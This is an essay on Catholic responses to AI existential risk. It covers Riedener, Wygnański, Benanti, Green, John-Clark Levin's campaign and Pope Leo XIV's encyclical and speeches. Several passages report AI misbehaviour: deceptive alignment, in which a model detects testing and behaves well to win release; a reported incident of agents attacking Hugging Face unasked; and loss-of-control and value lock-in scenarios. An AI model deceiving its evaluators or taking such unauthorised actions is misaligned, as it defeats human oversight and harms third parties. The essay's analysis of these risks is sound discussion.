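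A larger gap in the argument is that it doesn't explain how a duty of the whole species divides among its members. A negative duty forbids people to cause harm, and most Christians are not building dangerous AI. Someone who gives to famine relief instead of safety research has endangered nobody, yet Riedener concludes that Christians have strong reasons to move their donations towards reducing these risks. His argument applies most directly to the people who build, fund and regulate AI. For everyone else, supporting safety work looks much like the charity he wanted to distinguish it from.

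The duty of due care does not depend on extinction, which is an advantage for the Christians whom Brennan addressed. Someone who is sure that God will preserve the human race can make little use of Riedener's points about natural law and the loss of God's image. But recklessly endangering millions of people would still be wrong and prideful. The prohibition on recklessness does not rest on adding up future lives, so Brennan's objection does not affect it.

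### Objections from distance and trust

Riedener considers whether Christians should deal with nearer problems first. The Good Samaritan helped the wounded man in front of him, and Aquinas thought that people should love those closest to them more. Riedener answers that closeness matters for charity but not for harm, so an act that will kill someone in a thousand years is as wrong as one that will kill someone next month.

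The comparison is inexact because the victim in a thousand years will have lived, whereas most of the people lost through extinction would never exist. Riedener can reply that, on his premises, the wrong lies in abandoning humanity's purpose, usurping God's authority and destroying the best part of creation, none of which requires a victim.

He also answers believers who would leave extinction to God. Christians trust in providence, he says, but they should check their brakes as carefully as everyone else. Dominic Roser, who co-wrote the introduction to effective altruism that Brennan reviewed, sees a tension here. His chapter in the 2022 volume, as he and his colleagues summarise it, contrasts effective altruists' wish to take control of the world with a Christian tradition of giving up control and trusting God. Riedener takes this to mean that Christians may reasonably take fewer precautions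 than atheists. He calls that position unstable because, if God exists, people should take either full precautions or none.

This reply is too quick, because a climber who somewhat trusts the rope can sensibly take somewhat more risk. Riedener argues more convincingly that such limited trust would probably not change his practical conclusions, since the danger is still large even if a believer discounts it a little.

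### Wygnański on the value of future people

Peter Wygnański, a priest and former engineer, wrote *A Theologian’s Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk* while working on a doctorate in theology at Durham University. He studies what the Catholic Church could contribute to humanity's long-term safety. He thinks the Church can offer reasons to value future people and a motive to make sacrifices for them.

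Concern for distant generations is fairly new, even in Catholic teaching. Dermot Roantree (2025) traces it to the Cold War, when people first had reason to fear a disaster with no recovery, in *New thinking needed in the face of existential threats*, an editorial from the Irish Jesuit journal *Studies*. He finds a sign of this concern in a 1971 letter by Pope Paul VI. He also endorses the philosopher Hans Jonas's rule that people should act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". Like Riedener's duty, Jonas's rule restricts what people may do and does not require adding up welfare.

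Wygnański looks to scripture for reasons to value future people. God promised Abraham descendants as numerous as the stars, and Wygnański wonders whether Christians could take this literally, now that astronomers count at least two trillion galaxies. Jesus told his disciples to make disciples of all nations and set no time limit, so the Church's mission could extend to trillions of people not yet born. The Church may also be near the beginning of its history. Saint Peter could not have foreseen the basilica built where he died, and Augustine never had the spiritual exercises that Ignatius of Loyola wrote more than a thousand years later. If humanity ended now, the loss would include happiness, but also holiness and worship, which Riedener's utilitarian calculation does not count separately.

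Riedener doubts that Christian love is concerned with bringing happy people into existence, so he relies on duty. But Wygnański thinks that people can share God's fatherly love for their descendants. He borrows a description of parental love from Jonathan Schell, who wrote against nuclear weapons. Such love is unconditional, begins before the child exists, and "only wants him to be".

Jakub Synowiec, another contributor to the volume by Roser and colleagues, would not extend the command to love one's neighbour so far. He defines neighbours as people whom we can personally affect. Today that includes everyone alive, but not people in the far future, whom he thinks we have neither the knowledge nor the power to treat as neighbours. He is right about the knowledge, but the claim about power is harder to maintain if the present generation can decide whether any later ones will exist. In a talk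 to Christian effective altruists, *Why secular hope struggles to promote taking responsibility for the long-term future*, Wygnański says that the Gospel tells people to love all humanity as they would their closest family, and asks why that could not include future generations. This does not establish the opposite view, because it leaves Synowiec's reason unanswered.

### The motive for sacrifice

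In the same talk, Wygnański says that to act for future people, a person has to take three steps. They must accept a moral standard that requires sacrifice, see a chance to make a difference, and feel moved to act. His example is the cleaning of the Thames in the 1850s. Members of Parliament sat beside the filthy river and feared disease, so they acted out of self-interest, and later generations benefited. People alive today have no comparable self-interested reason to prevent extinction in some later century.

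Wygnański argues that secular ethics has trouble explaining what we owe to future people. Utilitarians must consider a future so vast that their calculations leave them unable to decide what to do. Defenders of rights have to explain how people who don't yet exist can have rights, and those who base morality on agreement can't negotiate with future generations. He thinks the Church can do better because it has settled beliefs about what a good human life is and teaches its members to regard one another as family. Catholics already feel a bond with Christians who died centuries ago, and he suggests that they could learn to feel one with future Christians.

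Wygnański develops the idea in a 2024 article, *Motivation from Joseph Ratzinger’s Eschatological Realism for Protecting Humanity’s Future*. A better future on earth always belongs to somebody else, so hoping for it motivates people only weakly. Ratzinger thought eternal life is different because it begins now, in a person's relationship with God. Christians who hope for it belong to one body with everyone who has lived or will live in Christ, and Wygnański expects this membership to make future people feel less like strangers.

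He has shown that Christian beliefs could support such a motive, but not that it works in practice. If the faith ordinarily produced the love that Wygnański describes, more than 3% of the practising Christians in Hautala's survey would probably have ranked people in the distant future as their first cause. He could answer that the Church has not yet taught it. The secular record is also better than he suggests, since a largely secular movement has persuaded many people to spend their careers on extinction risk.

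### What the two authors write about AI

Both men write about existential risk in general. Riedener lists AI alongside nuclear weapons and biotechnology, and mentions AI safety as one of several useful measures. Wygnański mentions "unaligned artificial intelligence" once in his essay, alongside engineered pandemics and climate change. Neither examines how likely people are to lose control of AI, so neither gives skeptics a reason to think it likely.

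Riedener also sets aside the outcome that people who fear loss of control often have in mind, in which AI systems kill or displace humanity and continue without it. He raises only a gentler version, in which people turn themselves into a non-human AI and leave mankind behind. He asks, but does not answer, whether they would then have missed their purpose or fulfilled it, and whether the universe might gain from "a more perfect form of reason".

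A hostile AI takeover is easier to judge by his premises. Humanity would not survive, and people would have badly overestimated their control over the machines. Only his premise about value is open to doubt, because it depends on whether a machine could know God. Catholics who believe that understanding requires a rational soul will say it could not, so for them a planet run by superintelligent machines would lack God's image, just as the planet with the lizard would.

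## Catholic advisers who oppose building superintelligence without proof of control

Riedener and Wygnański mention AI only in passing, as one danger among several, but two other Catholics have addressed it directly. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who teaches moral philosophy at LUISS, a university in Rome, opposes building superintelligence until scientists agree that people can control it. Brian Patrick Green, the Santa Clara ethicist, supports a slowdown, largely because people who build AI are asking for one. Both men advise the Vatican but do not speak for the Church.

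### Benanti's argument

Benanti sounded calmer in November 2023, when Instituto Humanitas Unisinos (2023), a Jesuit institute in Brazil, quoted him as saying that natural stupidity should frighten us more than artificial intelligence. Two years later he wrote *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* for Transformer, a publication about AI, and readers were debating it by December 2025. In it he describes superintelligence as technology meant to surpass "the faculties that define our species".

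He begins by writing that, for a Christian, being intelligent includes being wise, telling right from wrong and being drawn to what is true and beautiful. These belong to the soul, which he calls the "divine spark". He argues that a computer calculates probabilities, and that confusing this with wisdom is a "grave spiritual and ontological error", meaning a mistake about what kind of thing a machine is. He adds that an algorithm "cannot possess the breath of life", however well it imitates intelligence.

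He concludes that machines must serve people. He fears that people will unintentionally create a "new, lifeless authority", either by building systems they can't control or by handing over too many decisions. He calls both morally unacceptable. He therefore argues that superintelligence must not be developed without sufficient oversight, a "broad, verified scientific consensus" that people can build advanced AI safely and controllably, and clear public consent.

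Benanti argues that only humans have moral and legal agency, so he would give AI systems no rights and would hold developers, companies and governments responsible for what the systems do. He would never let a machine decide to kill someone or take away their liberty, whether in war, in court or in a hospital. He also wants binding treaties and a right to live without AI.

Benanti describes an outcome that resembles Christiano's middle case, in which humanity survives but no longer governs itself. He does not mention extinction or estimate how likely a loss of control is.

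### The appeal behind the essay

Most of Benanti's demands come from an appeal he helped write a few months earlier. *Fraternity in the age of AI* consists of eleven principles addressed to Pope Leo XIV, world leaders and "all People of Good Will". Its drafters presented it in Rome on 12 September 2025, at the World Meeting on Human Fraternity. St Peter's Basilica organised the meeting with three Catholic charities and foundations, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Audience with participants in the “World Meeting on Human Fraternity”* (2025).

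A member of the drafting group described the work in *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (2025), published in the newsletter LeggeZero. The Vatican's Fratelli Tutti Foundation started the project after Leo's election, and it took about a hundred days. On 11 September, after several online meetings, the group met in the Vatican and went through the text line by line, arguing over commas and the meaning of "superintelligence". Geoffrey Hinton and the historian Yuval Noah Harari followed online.

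A copy of the appeal, *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025), names 18 drafters, with Benanti as scientific coordinator and the journalist Riccardo Luna as coordinator. Among the others were:

- Yoshua Bengio, lead author of the International AI Safety Report
- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley
- Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute
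- Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist

The list also includes the musician will.i.am, whom LeggeZero counts among those who endorsed the finished text. The Nobel laureates Maria Ressa and Giorgio Parisi also signed, as did Miguel Benasayag.

Benanti covers all eleven principles in his essay, mostly in the same order and often in the same words, though he never mentions the appeal. The differences are small but informative:

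| Subject | The appeal | Benanti's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Human intelligence | "wisdom, moral reasoning, and orientation toward truth and beauty" | Almost the same words, with the claim that these are qualities of the soul |
| Uncontrollable systems | Morally unacceptable, and "must be legally prohibited" | Morally unacceptable |
| What scientists must agree on | That superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably" | That advanced AI "can be built safely and controllably" |
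| Testing | Independent tests before release | No mention of tests before release |
| Harmful design | Avoid "unintentional and catastrophic effects", such as addiction or loss of autonomy | Similar examples, without the word "catastrophic" |

The essay's demand is slightly weaker than the appeal's. Scientists might agree that someone could build a safe superintelligence and still doubt that a particular company, hurrying to beat its rivals, would build one. Benanti may have been shortening a list of principles for a general audience, but a government that adopted his version would ask for less.

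Benanti's main addition is the soul. The drafters came from different faiths, and none of their principles mentions God. LeggeZero describes the appeal as the joint work of "secular scientists, experts, entrepreneurs, activists, and lawyers". Benanti therefore shares his demand with secular campaigners, some of whom wrote it with him. During the meeting, Tegmark told a reporter that he would be delighted if the pope wrote that AI should be "our tool, not our master", according to Religion News Service's *Pope Leo urges ‘covenant of humanity’* (2025). Benanti's essay centers on the same contrast. In October he also signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban under similar conditions, as L'Indipendente reported in *Numerose figure pubbliche chiedono di bandire la superintelligenza artificiale* (2025).

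### Which premise carries the demand

Benanti would lift the ban on superintelligence once the public consented and scientists agreed that people could control it. His reason for the ban must therefore be something scientists can investigate, and the only candidate in the essay is whether people can keep control. If he objected because machines have no souls, the ban would have to be permanent, because no experiment will ever give them one and a scientific consensus about control would make no difference.

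Without the theology, the argument has two premises, both of which an atheist can accept. It is wrong to build a system that people may be unable to control, and nobody has shown that they could control a superintelligence. The requirement of public consent rests on a separate principle, that people should choose their own future, and scientists cannot consent on everyone's behalf.

The claim about the soul matters more if researchers solve the problem of control. If an obedient AI system made fewer mistakes than human judges, someone who cares only about results might let it pass sentence. Benanti would refuse, because he thinks that taking away a person's liberty must remain "a human burden". His belief in the soul also indirectly supports his refusal to grant AI rights, since he reserves rights for those who are capable of duties and moral reflection, and he counts moral reasoning among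 the soul's qualities. The doctrine is not strictly necessary for either conclusion, because the appeal reaches both without it.

Benanti's rule places the burden of proof on the builders, so he doesn't need to estimate the probability of disaster. This is an advantage because nobody can check such estimates. His condition is not met as long as experts disagree about loss of control, and Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that they do. But it is unclear what would count as proof. Tegmark asked Religion News Service why anyone should be free to release superintelligence when even a new pasta dish needs someone to check it first. Food inspectors know how to test pasta, but nobody has an agreed test for whether people can control a system smarter than its testers. Such a system might behave well only until it had the opportunity to do otherwise. If no such test is possible, the ban would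 be permanent in practice.

Benanti does not say who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus. The appeal's drafters wanted an independent institution with enforcement powers. LeggeZero compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, with inspectors who would visit large AI laboratories.

### What Benanti's readers objected to

One reader of Transformer agreed with most of the essay but disliked its talk of a divine spark. Even if humans have souls and AIs don't, the reader wrote, "that doesn't mean we know what exactly souls *do*". Someone who believes creativity requires a soul might wrongly assume that AI could never be creative enough to be dangerous.

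This is a good objection to anyone who finds the doctrine reassuring, as David Watts seems to, but Benanti doesn't find it reassuring. He allows that machines may reach "the functional benchmarks" of AGI and doubts only that they would have subjective experience, which he says an algorithm probably cannot produce. His demand doesn't depend on a limit to what a soulless machine can do, and such a limit would weaken it, because nobody needs to ban a machine that could never escape human control.

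He is partly to blame for the confusion. He says that developers want to surpass the faculties that define humanity, but he also says that those faculties belong to the soul, which would make the project impossible. He could have avoided this by distinguishing what a machine achieves from how it achieves it, since a system could plan better than any general without having wisdom in his sense.

The same reader thought it unwise to torture something merely because one believes it has no soul. Benanti's stated test for rights is moral capacity rather than having a soul, but the worry still applies, because an animal has no duties and can still suffer. His case against uncontrollable systems does not depend on whether AI systems deserve rights.

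In December 2025 another reader argued that binding rules were premature. The reader said that governments that regulate under deep uncertainty may create an appearance of control while limiting what anyone can learn, and that most AI systems were "narrow, fragile, and still coupled to human oversight". The point about learning has some force, and Dario Amodei later made a similar point when explaining why a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. But waiting works only if people can recover from their mistakes, and a loss of control may be permanent. The description of AI as narrow and fragile was also soon out of date. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to.

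A third reader largely agreed with Benanti and asked, "How are you going to stop it?" Benanti's case is least developed on this question. He calls for treaties and "red lines" but does not explain why rival governments would accept them.

Superintelligence is also only one of his concerns. When Decode39 interviewed him for *The AI encyclical is a compass for the unknown* in May 2026, he spoke mainly about a few private companies gaining unaccountable power through AI, which he insisted was already happening. He did not mention superintelligence, but the interview was about the pope's new encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, and he may have been following its emphasis.

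### Green and the people closest to the technology

Green came to the ethics of technology through nuclear weapons. After university he volunteered in the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested its largest bombs. He said in Comment's *Technocracy and Encounter* that almost all his students there had some family history of radiation or other harm from technology. He now belongs to the AI Research Group, a circle of North American theologians, philosophers and ethicists. Gaudet, Herzfeld and colleagues, who led the writing of the group's first book, say its members came together at the invitation of the Vatican's Centre for Digital Culture. Straus (2026) writes in *What Makes Us Human in the Age of AI?* that the group grew out of a request by Pope Francis, who asked Bishop Paul Tighe to find out who was building AI and who was thinking seriously about its ethics.

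In 2024 Green had not decided whether AI development should slow down. In *A Catholic Vision for a Positive Future* (2024), he took five values from Aquinas: survival, the long-term survival of the species, life in society, education and truth. He argued that nobody can consistently reject them, because reasoning itself depends on them. He presented this as a philosophical argument that doesn't require belief in God. But the argument has a gap, because if machines could reason, reasoning might continue after humanity was gone. His religious premise that God commands people to love one another closes this gap, because they can't do so if they are extinct.

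He valued human survival, but that did not settle how fast AI should be developed, since people who want to speed it up also say they are protecting humanity. He wrote that it was "unclear" who was right, and that a few small groups were running the experiment without a control group. But he thought the Church's wish to protect mankind from self-destruction favoured caution.

By 2026 Green had come to support slowing AI development. In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic warned that AI might soon design its own successors. Green praised the warning and explained the danger to Christian in *Catholic expert commends Anthropic for global call to slow down AI*. An AI system that designs the next one also chooses that system's values. The first system's values, including any mistakes, then become "locked-in" for later systems, and people may no longer be able to correct them.

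That explains how control could be lost, but gives no reason to think the danger is near. Green's reason, when he spoke to Christian in September, was the testimony of the people closest to the technology. Benanti's essay offers no comparable reason to expect superintelligence soon.

The argument is stronger for capabilities, which employees see before the public does, than for the probability of a catastrophe, about which insiders disagree. Employees may also have interests of their own. Green knows Anthropic unusually well. He reviewed the constitution it wrote to guide Claude's behaviour and joined other Catholic scholars in a court brief supporting the company against the US government, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *The Priest Inside Anthropic’s A.I.*. He also attended the company's meeting with Christian leaders, where some guests at first wondered whether it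 was looking for political allies. He found the staff "very sincere" but asked about their blind spots, as the Center notes in *Can AI be a ‘Child of God’?*. These contacts make him better able to judge whether Anthropic's employees mean what they say, but he isn't independent, and sincere people can still be wrong about the risk. His case is stronger because the September warnings came from several competing companies.

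Green's account of human uniqueness fits the warnings more easily than Benanti's does. In *Pope Leo XIV and Human Dignity in the Age of AI*, a summer 2026 webinar held by the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that AI models learn from human language but operate in a "very alien" way. He asked what would remain for people if they built a machine more intelligent than themselves, and answered that love would, because people are made in the image of a loving God. He told Straus that AI would at some point become "superhumanly manipulative". A Catholic who agrees with Green can accept everything computer scientists predict about machine intelligence without giving up any part of the doctrine.

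When a bishop at the webinar asked what lawmakers should do now to avoid regrets later, Green mentioned nuclear weapons and then turned to protecting children and schools. He does not treat superintelligence as the first problem for lawmakers. The slowdown he supports would also restrict AI companies less than Benanti's rule. They could comply with it and still build superintelligence a few years late, whereas Benanti would bar them from building it until they had shown that people could control it.

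## The campaign to have the Vatican study AGI, and the pope's response

Benanti and Green speak only for themselves. John-Clark Levin has been trying since 2025 to get the Vatican, as an institution, to study AGI. He is a research lead at Kurzweil Technologies, the laboratory of the computer scientist and futurist Ray Kurzweil, and is also well connected among Catholics. Pope Leo XIV, then Robert Prevost, twice visited Levin's high school. Levin thinks very few people belong to both worlds.

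In *The race to AGI-pill the pope*, a December 2025 article for The Verge, Robert Hart reported that Levin had assembled a loose network of about three dozen academics, scientists, policy researchers and priests. To "AGI-pill" someone is Silicon Valley slang for convincing them that AGI is a real and perhaps imminent possibility. The group, which Levin half-jokingly calls the "AI Avengers", meets online to plan how to get the Vatican to think harder about the more extreme possibilities of AI.

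Max Tegmark had lobbied the Vatican on the subject before Levin did, and had asked for much more. According to McLellan in The Irish Catholic, Tegmark told a forum at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, the Vatican's scientific advisory body, in October 2024 that the Church should press for a pause in developing AGI and superintelligence until someone worked out how to control them.

### What Levin asked for

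He wanted the Vatican to accept that AGI is possible and may come soon, and to hold a formal scientific consultation on it. Experts from around the world would inform the pope, probably through the Pontifical Academy of Sciences or its sister academy for the social sciences. Pope Francis had done something similar with climate change. Levin told Hart that his group was not suggesting "theological innovations".

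He insisted that the consultation treat AGI as its own subject, not as a sub-topic of AI. He said that studying only today's AI would be like studying the Industrial Revolution by looking only at the spinning jenny, the machine that let one worker spin several threads at once. He also thought the Vatican had to move faster than usual, because if it waited for certainty, it would act too late to prevent a danger that seemed to him only several years away.

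The comparison with climate change is helpful but imperfect. Climate scientists could show Francis decades of measurements and broad agreement about the cause. People who take AGI seriously do not agree on what it is, as Hart points out, or on when it will arrive. Leo could still learn from a consultation how widely the experts disagree and which facts would change their minds, though he would not get a settled finding. He would not have to believe in AGI before holding one.

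Levin described the dangers he has in mind in Catholic Futurist's podcast episode *Can the Pope stop the AI arms race?* He considers stories about robots turning evil often a distraction, though not completely implausible, and prefers to talk about engineered viruses. He says natural viruses face a trade-off between spreading easily and killing their hosts. The virus that causes COVID-19 spread through the air but killed perhaps 1% of the people it infected, or as many as 5% without treatment. Ebola kills between 25% and 90% but is much less contagious. Levin fears that a future AI system could find a genetic sequence for a virus that both spreads easily and kills its hosts, and he calls such a system "the only missing ingredient". This overstates the case, since somebody would still need the laboratory skill to make the virus.

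This danger requires someone who wants to use the virus, so it is a case of misuse rather than lost control. Levin also worries about lost control, and describes deceptive alignment, in which a model detects that its makers are testing it and behaves well so that they will release it. He says researchers have already seen models reason this way in the laboratory.

Two other guests had different worries. Michael Baggot, a priest who teaches bioethics at a pontifical university in Rome, feared that good people would take reckless risks with military AI because they believed a rival country would otherwise get ahead. William Jones, who works at the Future of Life Institute, worried most that people would hand over decisions to AI bit by bit for decades. He recalled that an American archbishop, speaking of nuclear weapons, had called it blasphemous to try to create something with godlike power.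 Jones thought the word could well apply to AGI.

### Why the Vatican

The Holy See has almost no economic or military power, but it has 1.4 billion Catholics, a worldwide network of diplomats and institutions, and a reputation for neutrality that could help it bring the United States and China together. Hart adds that Leo has unusual advantages. He is the first American pope, which might make it easier for him to talk to the mostly American companies trying to build AGI, and he has a degree in mathematics.

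Levin told Catholic Futurist that AGI would affect all eight billion people on earth, and that no single government has the moral standing to decide which risks everyone else should run. He wanted the Church to call for international democratic control of AGI, and the pope to mediate between Washington and Beijing. He noted that the American vice-president, JD Vance, had suggested in May 2025 that Leo could play such a role. Non-Catholics might fairly ask what standing the pope has to act for them, but Levin was asking him to bring the parties together, not to choose the risks.

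Levin does not expect the two countries to stop racing altogether, but he hopes they might give up particular practices that are too dangerous for either side, if each could be reasonably confident that the other had done the same. His analogy is research that makes viruses deadlier in order to develop vaccines. Scientists dispute whether anyone should do it, but even its defenders would condemn someone who did it on an open bench without gloves or a mask. This demands far less than Benanti's ban on superintelligence, so rival governments might find it easier to accept.

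After the encyclical came out, Levin gave another reason in a podcast transcribed in ChinaTalk's *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude*. He said some researchers at AI companies feel uneasy about what they are building, but see their colleagues carrying on and conclude that the problem is theirs alone. A public warning from someone as widely respected as the pope could show them that others share their doubts. The employees' statement of July 2026 supports part of this, since it showed that many of them wanted a way to slow down, although they found this out without the pope.

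The plan is weakest on China. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk said on the podcast that the Vatican has a complicated relationship with Beijing and that he could not see how it would gain influence there. Levin replied that China wants markets and diplomatic power in the global South, where Leo has a large following, so a pope who spoke for those countries might shift China's incentives "at the margins".

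### The letter of November 2025

Levin went to Rome for a conference on AI ethics shortly after Leo's election in 2025 and began gathering his network when he returned. In November he went back for the Builders AI Forum, a meeting for people who develop AI products to serve the Church's mission. Leo did not take part but sent a short message, which urged the participants to make sure AI served human dignity and the common good but did not mention AGI. The forum's workshops dealt with healthcare, education and robotics, so Levin organised a dinner and a seminar on AGI alongside them. More people wanted to come to the dinner than the venue could hold, and the interest among clergy surprised him.

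Someone at the seminar offered Levin a spare place at a group audience with Leo later that week. Levin prepared a one-page letter and hoped to speak briefly with the pope. But the Vatican merged two groups and moved them to a larger room, which left no time for personal conversations. Levin handed the letter to one of Leo's secretaries.

Levin did not show Hart the full letter but summarised it. It praised what Leo had already done about AI, urged him to open a formal scientific consultation on AGI and offered help from people who study the subject. Levin expected no more than a form reply. He said that even if Leo agreed with every word, preparing and carrying out a consultation would take a long time.

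Levin was encouraged that nobody he had approached at the Vatican had called AGI impossible or called him a heretic. This is weak evidence of support, because officials can listen politely without intending to act. He also told Hart that many technology companies had been coming to the Vatican to promote their own priorities. Hart found this credible but could not verify it, because the Vatican keeps such meetings private.

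### What the encyclical says about control

Leo signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 15 May 2026. He spoke in person when the Vatican presented it ten days later, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic known for studying what happens inside AI models, also spoke.

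Leo did not discuss AGI, despite the presence of a man whose company warns of catastrophe. Levin told ChinaTalk that the encyclical does not engage with AGI or superintelligence at all and does not mention existential risk. This surprised him because *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican note on AI published sixteen months earlier, had at least touched on those subjects. The Vatican therefore already knew of them, and Benanti had published his essay in the meantime.

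The omission does not prove that Leo rejected Levin's argument. When Levin delivered his letter, it was already an open secret among Vatican observers that Leo was preparing an encyclical on AI. According to Levin, popes usually work out the main ideas with a few theological advisers and then consult more widely over several months. If that process was already under way, Leo would have had to revise the text to include Levin's argument.

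Leo may also have wanted to focus on harms that are already visible. He quotes Gandalf, the wizard in J. R. R. Tolkien's novels, who says that nobody has to "master all the tides of the world" and that people should do what good they can in their own time. ChinaTalk's analyst takes this to mean that people who neglect AI's present problems won't be able to deal with later ones. This is sensible, but if AGI is only a few years away, preparing for it is also a task for the present generation.

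Leo does write about control in the encyclical, mostly in a passage about "disarming" AI. He says this means freeing AI from monopolies and from the race for ever more powerful algorithms, and rejecting the idea that technical power "automatically confers the right to govern". It does not mean rejecting technology, he writes, "but preventing it from dominating humanity". He considers regulation alone insufficient. In later speeches he also cites the encyclical for two narrower principles: that people are responsible for guiding, changing and sometimes rejecting the uses of AI, and that they must keep effective oversight of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force.

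The passage on disarmament is mainly about some people using AI to rule others. Governments seek dominance over their rivals, companies seek monopolies, and the public has no say. In the loss-of-control argument, the developers lose power too. The phrase about technology dominating humanity is broad enough to cover that case, but the surrounding text doesn't describe machines that resist correction. The two worries support some of the same measures. If competition makes companies skimp on safeguards, ending the race would reduce both dangers, whichever one Leo had in mind. In September, the Associated Press reporter Nicole Winfield summarised the encyclical as a call for robust regulation and a slowdown.

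### How Levin judged it

Levin called the encyclical "a strong start" and thought it generally balanced. He admired the passage on disarmament, which he read as Leo telling the world to "knock it off". But he said that if AGI is coming soon, Leo has described a world without the changes Levin expects AGI to bring. He hopes for another encyclical, devoted to AGI, in the coming years.

Levin worried about Leo's statement that AI systems "do not understand what they produce". He told ChinaTalk that the statement is correct about today's models in the narrow theological sense that Leo intends, but he feared that ordinary readers would conclude that AI cannot do dangerous things that would require deep understanding in a human.

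Levin was most struck by Cardinal Michael Czerny's remark at the presentation that whether the most advanced AI systems can be conscious is "a serious question, one that deserves attention and further study". Levin was pleased that a senior cardinal had said so within feet of the pope. The study he had asked for, however, was about what AI systems might do and how soon.

Tim Hwang of the Institute for Christian Machine Intelligence, who appeared on the same podcast, was less concerned about the missing terms. He said everybody now agrees that some kind of takeoff is under way, so the question of whether someone believes in AGI is obsolete. He cared more about the staff and money the Vatican would put behind the encyclical, and suggested that the Vatican set up its own alignment laboratory. Hwang exaggerated the agreement, since four months later the president of the United States was calling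 fears of AI going rogue a "hoax".

### Leo's remarks in September 2026

The industry's calls for a slowdown that September brought the subject to Vatican officials' attention. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Secretary of State, called for international cooperation and said that "the future of humanity" was at stake, according to The Catholic Herald's *Cardinal Parolin on AI*.

On 24 September Leo addressed the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, one of the two bodies that Levin had hoped would run a consultation. In *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences*, Leo XIV (2026) listed surveillance, manipulation, discrimination, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and the heavy use of energy and water among the risks of AI, but did not include AGI. He then turned to climate change and praised the Academy's summits on climate resilience over the past two years. "We cannot respond to these challenges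 only after disaster has already struck," he said. He was referring to floods and droughts, but Levin makes the same argument about AGI.

Four days later, on the flight home from France, a reporter raised the subject Leo had left out, asking what the United States and China should do to prevent AI from posing catastrophic risks to humanity. Winfield's *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’* reports that he said people needed to sit down and talk about the problem and could not "just sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen". He thought the concerns of many experts deserved to be taken seriously and did not accept that they were "fake news" spread for financial or other benefit. Gavin Merrifield of Christians in Science had expressed a similar suspicion about the companies.

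Leo also said he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night. The Tablet's *Aboard Papal Plane From France, Pope Leo XIV Says He's Not Losing* (2026) emphasised that the prospect of AI destroying humanity did not keep him awake, while McLellan's *Pope Leo says alarm over AI is not 'fake news,' but remains* led with his defence of the warnings. The two reports differ in emphasis but are consistent. Leo did not say whether he was calm because he thought a catastrophe unlikely, because he trusted God or because he expected people to act in time.

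### The meeting of 30 October

A month later the Vatican held a meeting much closer to what Levin had wanted. The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, worked with Tegmark's Future of Life Institute to organise a day of dialogue with scientists on the future of AI. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI* lists Tegmark, Stuart Russell and members of the Vatican's new commission on AI among the participants.

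Russell said that the leading developers are trying to produce superhuman machines and that, by their own admission, success would bring "a good chance" of killing everyone. He wanted them to turn instead to kinds of AI that people can be guaranteed to control. Tegmark quoted AI executives who had predicted that AI would be in charge instead of humans, and said that the Vatican could help steer development onto a "pro-human path". The Academy's president spoke more cautiously of different perspectives and the shared question of how to keep AI at the service of the human person and the common good.

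*Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026) is a participant's account. Before the group met Leo, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry's claims, attended a small private session and commented on talks there by Tegmark, Russell and Valérie Pisano. He agreed with Russell that the industry's current path is untenable, with Pisano that people wrongly treat that path as inevitable, and with many of Tegmark's recommendations for what the commission might propose, though he does not list them. His agreement carries some weight because he is known for stressing what AI systems lack, so he can't easily be accused of believing the industry's marketing.

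Leo then addressed the participants. Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, told them that he thought they shared a certain unease about the development of AI, and that not enough was being done. He offered five considerations:

1. The future of AI is not predetermined, so people are responsible for guiding it and, when necessary, for rejecting some of its uses.
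2. Machines are "tools, not persons", and giving them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility.
3. People must never delegate certain decisions, and governments should move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.
4. AI must serve the common good and not just a privileged few.
5. The world needs institutions, especially international ones, that can put known ethical principles into practice.

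Under the first heading, Leo said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than a hugely powerful one whose effects nobody can properly predict or control. This is the closest he has come in these speeches to the loss-of-control argument. He ranked the powerful system lower but did not prohibit it. Unlike Benanti's rule, his statement would let a company build a superintelligence on the mere promise of making it reliable.

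He evidently saw no conflict between this preference and his belief that machines are only tools, since he expressed both within a minute or two. He called them tools for a practical reason. If the law treated an AI system as a person, the people it harmed would have to confront "a faceless entity" instead of the company that made it. Anyone who fears loss of control can welcome this view, because a developer who has to pay for the damage has a reason to prevent it.

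He called the need for institutions perhaps the most urgent of the five challenges. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people could examine and challenge decisions about AI. Amodei's September plan overlaps with this, though it aimed to control the pace of development.

### How much Leo accepts

Leo accepts that an AI catastrophe is possible. When asked on the plane about catastrophic risks to humanity, he said that the view that it is "not going to happen" was probably not the most responsible one.

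The pope only partly accepts the case for urgency. He wants governments and companies to act, and he told the scientists that the right direction is already clear but that not enough is happening to move forward. But the institutions he called for in October would deal with issues ranging from border databases to access to medicine. He has given no probability or date for a catastrophe, and has not asked anyone to prioritize it over AI's other harms.

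Leo has taken no position on extinction. Russell raised it directly at the October meeting, and Leo neither repeated the claim nor rejected it. His remark about sleeping at night could equally mean that he thinks God would prevent extinction or that he thinks it is improbable.

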